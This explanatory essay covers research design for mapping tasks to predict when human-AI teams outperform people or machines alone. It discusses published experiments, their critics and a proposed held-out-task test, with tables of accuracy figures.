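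After running experiments at some points on the map, researchers fit a model that predicts the results at points they haven't tried. They then test the predictions with new experiments and update the model.

Researchers can't try every combination of choices. Eight yes-or-no choices allow 2⁸ = 256 different experiments, 20 allow over a million, and 30 allow over a billion. One solution is active learning, in which researchers start with a few random experiments, fit a model to the results, and use it to choose the most informative experiments to run next.

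Almaatouq and colleagues give an example from psychology. In an earlier experiment, a cue that people couldn't consciously see appeared to influence whether they favored speed or accuracy. Baribault and colleagues randomly varied 16 features of that experiment across nearly 5,000 small versions. The cues had this effect only in versions where people could see them. Repeating the original experiment with more people would probably not have revealed this.

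### What do critics say?

Some critics doubt that anyone can list the dimensions. In commentaries published with the 2024 article, Gollwitzer and Prager argue that researchers can define and measure the same concept in many ways, so the space may be infinite. Primbs and colleagues add that anyone who dislikes a result can blame a missing dimension.

Almaatouq and colleagues reply that the list of dimensions doesn't have to be complete at the start. If two experiments at the same point give different results, researchers should look for a missing dimension. If a dimension makes no difference, they can drop it. This is a reasonable way to improve a map, as long as researchers test each revised version on new tasks.

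Another commentator, Mandel, suspects that some behavior depends so much on context that no result generalizes. Almaatouq and colleagues reply that this would be worth knowing, and that sampling many experiments is a good way to find out.

Studying tasks one paper at a time is also expensive. Almaatouq and colleagues estimate that a typical paper takes $100,000 of labor but only about $1,000 of data collection, so a research program that explores about 100 points over a few decades can cost tens of millions of dollars. They think one integrative experiment could explore the same points for about $2 million, half for data and half for labor, even if it needed ten times as much data as the whole program.

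That estimate relies on cheap online participants. Doctors' and judges' time costs far more, and the randomized bail trial in Dane County took about two and a half years to test one risk score in one court.

Social scientist Milena Tsvetkova worries about who would lead such large projects. She supports a shared database of how experiments differ, but argues that it doesn't require combining research into a few big teams, which might sideline less wealthy labs and unusual ideas. Almaatouq and colleagues reply that small labs could cheaply share the software and methods once someone has built them.

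Tsvetkova seems right that independent labs could make their results comparable by measuring the same things. But if they choose tasks independently, they might all choose similar ones, leaving large gaps in the map.

Other critics fear that prediction will replace explanation. Hoffman, Quillien and Burum, along with Smaldino, want theories to identify causes. Vandekerckhove argues in *Commensurability engineering is first and foremost a theoretical exercise* that researchers need a theory that covers different experiments before they can compare them. Almaatouq and colleagues would judge a theory mainly by how well it predicts the results of new experiments, including ones under new conditions. They accept that the most accurate theory may be too complicated to give people a feeling of understanding.

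Causes still matter, however. Suppose people gain more from machine help on text than on images, but only because the machines in the sample were better at text. A map that uses "text or image" as a predictor would do well until someone released a better image model. To predict results after that change, researchers would need to know that the machine's accuracy was the cause.

### What carries over to people with machines?

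The 24 dimensions describe a task's materials and goals, which stay the same whoever does it. Hu and colleagues treat details such as complexity as features of a particular version of a task, and researchers can add them as extra dimensions. When people work with machines, these details may matter most. The performance margin depends on the people and the model, prior beliefs depend on the people, and stakes depend on the payoffs.

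A human-AI map therefore couldn't give "medical diagnosis" a single position. On the questions Chanda and colleagues wrote, for example, switching from Llama 4 to GPT-5 would raise the margin by 26 points without changing the task. Each position on the map would have to represent a specific combination of task, people, model and payoffs.

The margin is also harder to measure than the team dimensions, which raters can score from a description. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) notes that people often don't know how well a language model will do, because they can use it on tasks it wasn't specially trained for. Researchers would have to test both people and the model before placing a new task on the map.

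Some of the 24 dimensions, such as physical effort, would be of little use because decision tasks hardly differ on them. But the best predictor for teams, whether people can recognize a right answer once it is explained, may also matter here. People who can do so could accept a machine's good suggestions and reject its bad ones. This might help with a logic puzzle, but no explanation given at a bail hearing can prove that a defendant will return to court.

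The method of mapping tasks is more likely to carry over than the map itself. Almaatouq told MIT Sloan that managers shouldn't assume a finding transfers between tasks "just because the tasks seem similar", and advised them to map their own organizations' tasks.

### Three tasks, with familiar and unfamiliar cases

Liu and colleagues ran one of the earlier human-AI experiments that used the same design for several tasks. Online workers predicted whether defendants would violate the terms of pretrial release, whether defendants would reoffend within two years, or which of five professions a short biography described. Each task had 1,296 participants, divided among six conditions that provided different kinds of help or none.

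Only half of each person's 20 cases resembled the machine's training data. For the two tasks about defendants, the researchers trained the machine only on older defendants, then also tested it on those under 25 or 26. For the biographies, they trained it on longer texts and also tested it on shorter ones.

| Task | Cases | People alone | Machine alone | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial violation | Familiar | 60.9% | 68.4% | 7.5 points |
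| Pretrial violation | Unfamiliar | 55.9% | 55.0% | −0.9 points |
| Reoffending | Familiar | 60.0% | 65.5% | 5.5 points |
| Reoffending | Unfamiliar | 54.5% | 56.1% | 1.6 points |
| Profession | Familiar | 63.5% | 84.1% | 20.6 points |
| Profession | Unfamiliar | 68.4% | 76.6% | 8.2 points |

Liu and colleagues expected people to add more on unfamiliar cases, where the machine is weaker. People came closer to the machine's accuracy on those cases but never significantly beat it, so even a margin close to zero was not enough for synergy.

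A similar margin also didn't guarantee similar augmentation. On unfamiliar biographies, the margin was 8.2 points, and most kinds of help during the task made people significantly more accurate. On familiar pretrial cases, the margin was 7.5 points, but no kind of help made a significant difference. We can't tell why, because the tasks differ in too many other ways, such as their format (text for the biographies, a list of seven facts for the pretrial profiles) and the number of possible answers (five for the biographies, two for the pretrial profiles).

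People's agreement with the machine also varied by task. It was generally higher for familiar cases on both tasks about defendants, by about 10 points, but slightly higher for unfamiliar ones on the biographies. Liu and colleagues suggest that people trusted their own reading of longer biographies and turned to the machine when the text was too short. On the pretrial task, however, people who never saw the machine's predictions also agreed with them more often on familiar cases, so at least part of that difference must come from the cases rather than from reliance.

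### Larger experiments

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used nine sets of questions and one model, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The 1,886 questions covered expert knowledge, facts, long texts and deception. More than 420 people answered them without help.

The model did better than individual people on every set, by about 4 to 38 points. The margin was 4, 8 and 14 points on the three deception sets, 36 on the hotel reviews and 19 on the false plans, so "deception detection" is too broad a label to predict a margin.

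Xu and colleagues first had a computer choose between the human and model answers based on the confidence in each. Excluding one set on which the model was almost perfect, this combination was right 69.3% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the model alone. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even choosing perfectly every time would have raised accuracy to about 78%.

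The researchers then tested two kinds of help on 191 questions where the model was least confident. In one, people saw the model's two most likely answers, with brief explanations, before choosing their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, but the model alone scored 37.7%, so there was hardly any synergy. People improved mostly by adopting the model's correct suggestions.

In the other, the model split each question into parts and asked people for help with the parts it was unsure about. The effect varied greatly between sets. The last column shows the change from people's unaided accuracy on the low-confidence questions, while the other columns cover a wider selection of questions.

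| Question set | Person alone | Model alone | Margin | Change from splitting questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search (facts) | 58.5% | 86.7% | 28.2 points | +10 points |
| QuALITY (long texts) | 51.5% | 80.6% | 29.1 points | +25 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 9.5% | 19.3% | 9.8 points | +18 points |
| Hidden Agenda (deception) | 77.8% | 81.7% | 3.9 points | 0 |
| SHADE-Arena (deception) | 43.8% | 57.8% | 14.0 points | 0 |
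| Web of Lies (deception) | 73.3% | 81.7% | 8.4 points | 0 |

The margin doesn't explain this pattern, because Humanity's Last Exam had a narrower margin than SHADE-Arena but a much larger gain. Xu and colleagues suspect that splitting up a conversation separates its topics, which doesn't help people judge whether someone is being deceptive. This is plausible, but each deception set supplied only about ten low-confidence questions. The model also wrote the final answer from the parts, so this wasn't strictly a human-AI decision task.

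Other large experiments cover a narrower range of tasks. Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, assigned 2,310 people to human-human or human-AI teams, all of which did marketing work. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* examines who benefits from AI and on which tasks, using data from 667 people who solved reasoning problems with and without it.

### Why three tasks can't separate three dimensions

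More participants make the result for each task more precise, but they don't help researchers find out which difference between tasks matters. Suppose three experiments give these invented results:

| Task | Margin | People who know little about the subject | Bonus for a right answer | Gain from machine help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 points | 10% | 5 cents | 2 points |
| B | 10 points | 30% | 15 cents | 6 points |
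| C | 20 points | 50% | 25 cents | 10 points |

One researcher thinks the margin matters and calculates the gain as 2 + 0.4 × margin. Another thinks prior knowledge matters and calculates it as 0.2 × the percentage of people who know little. A third thinks stakes matter and calculates it as 0.4 × the bonus in cents. All three formulas fit the results perfectly, and so does any average of them. Testing more people on the same tasks wouldn't show which formula is right.

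New tasks that break the pattern would:

| New task | Margin | Know little | Bonus | Margin formula | Knowledge formula | Stakes formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 20 points | 10% | 5 cents | 10 points | 2 points | 2 points |
| E | 0 points | 50% | 5 cents | 2 points | 10 points | 2 points |

If the gain is 10 points on task D and 2 on task E, only the margin formula survives.

Three tasks would be too few even if the dimensions didn't rise together. A formula with a weight for each of the three dimensions and a constant has four unknowns, which three results can't determine. Four well-chosen tasks could determine them, but the formula would then fit all four exactly, leaving no task to test it on. If the effect of one dimension can depend on the others, the formula has eight unknowns.

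Dimensions are also correlated in real data. In their 2026 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that AI alone clearly outperformed people alone on decision tasks, while the two performed more similarly on creation tasks. An apparent effect of task type could therefore be an effect of the performance margin between AI and people, or the reverse.

### What would a human-AI test look like?

Unlike Hu and colleagues, experimenters can change the margin by switching models and the stakes by changing the payoffs, without changing the task. They can also change some people's beliefs with a short tutorial.

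A test might fit a model to 40 tasks and check its predictions on 20 others. The 60 tasks would include detecting fake reviews, making predictions about defendants, diagnosing from written cases, and others chosen to fill gaps in the map. Each task would have four versions, combining a weaker or stronger machine with low or high payoffs. Half the people in each version would take a tutorial first.

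With 50 people per version, this requires 60 × 4 × 50 = 12,000 sessions, or 2,400 people if each does five tasks. Another 1,200 people could do the tasks alone, with 50 at each payoff level. The total of 3,600 is about three times the number Hu and colleagues recruited. For such comparisons on a limited budget, *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) recommends collecting more human-only or machine-only results where they are hard to predict or the comparison is hard to settle, and fewer where they are expensive.

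Before the main experiment, researchers would measure the margin, what people believe about the task, and how often people and the machine get the same cases wrong. They should use different people to measure the margin and to calculate the gain, because a single group that happened to do badly working alone could inflate both.

In the main experiment, participants would answer each case alone, see the machine's answer and then give a final answer. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* lists eight patterns of right and wrong answers. Researchers could sort the cases into these patterns to see whether a person gained by accepting good advice or by rejecting bad advice. Every task should give the same amount of feedback, because *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* suggests that feedback may itself change the result.

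The researchers would publish their predictions for the 20 held-out tasks before running them. They would have to hold out all versions of a task together, since a model fitted to one version of the fake-review task would already contain information about the others.

The easiest baseline to beat is the average of the 40 fitted tasks. A better one is a formula that uses only the margin, the best single predictor so far. If the full map predicts no better than this formula, measuring beliefs and stakes adds nothing useful to the predictions. Broad categories such as "high-risk" and "low-risk" should also be a baseline, because McGrath's categories seemed sensible too.

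The strength of the evidence depends heavily on the number of held-out tasks. If the map were no better than a baseline, it would have about an even chance of predicting the result more accurately on each task. It would beat the baseline on all of five tasks about 3% of the time by luck, so even a perfect record would be only modest evidence. Winning on 15 of 20 tasks would be stronger evidence, since 15 or more wins would happen by luck only about 2% of the time.

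Researchers could then repeat the held-out tasks with a model released after they published their predictions. They would measure the new margin and the new overlap in mistakes but keep the same formula. If the formula's predictions became much worse, it probably relied on some feature of the old models rather than on a lasting cause.

Even a successful map would describe only short tasks done by online workers. Hu and colleagues limited their map to laboratory tasks and expect that extending it to real workplaces will require redefining what a task is. Researchers could use the map to predict the result of a new court trial on bail decisions and publish the prediction before the first hearing.
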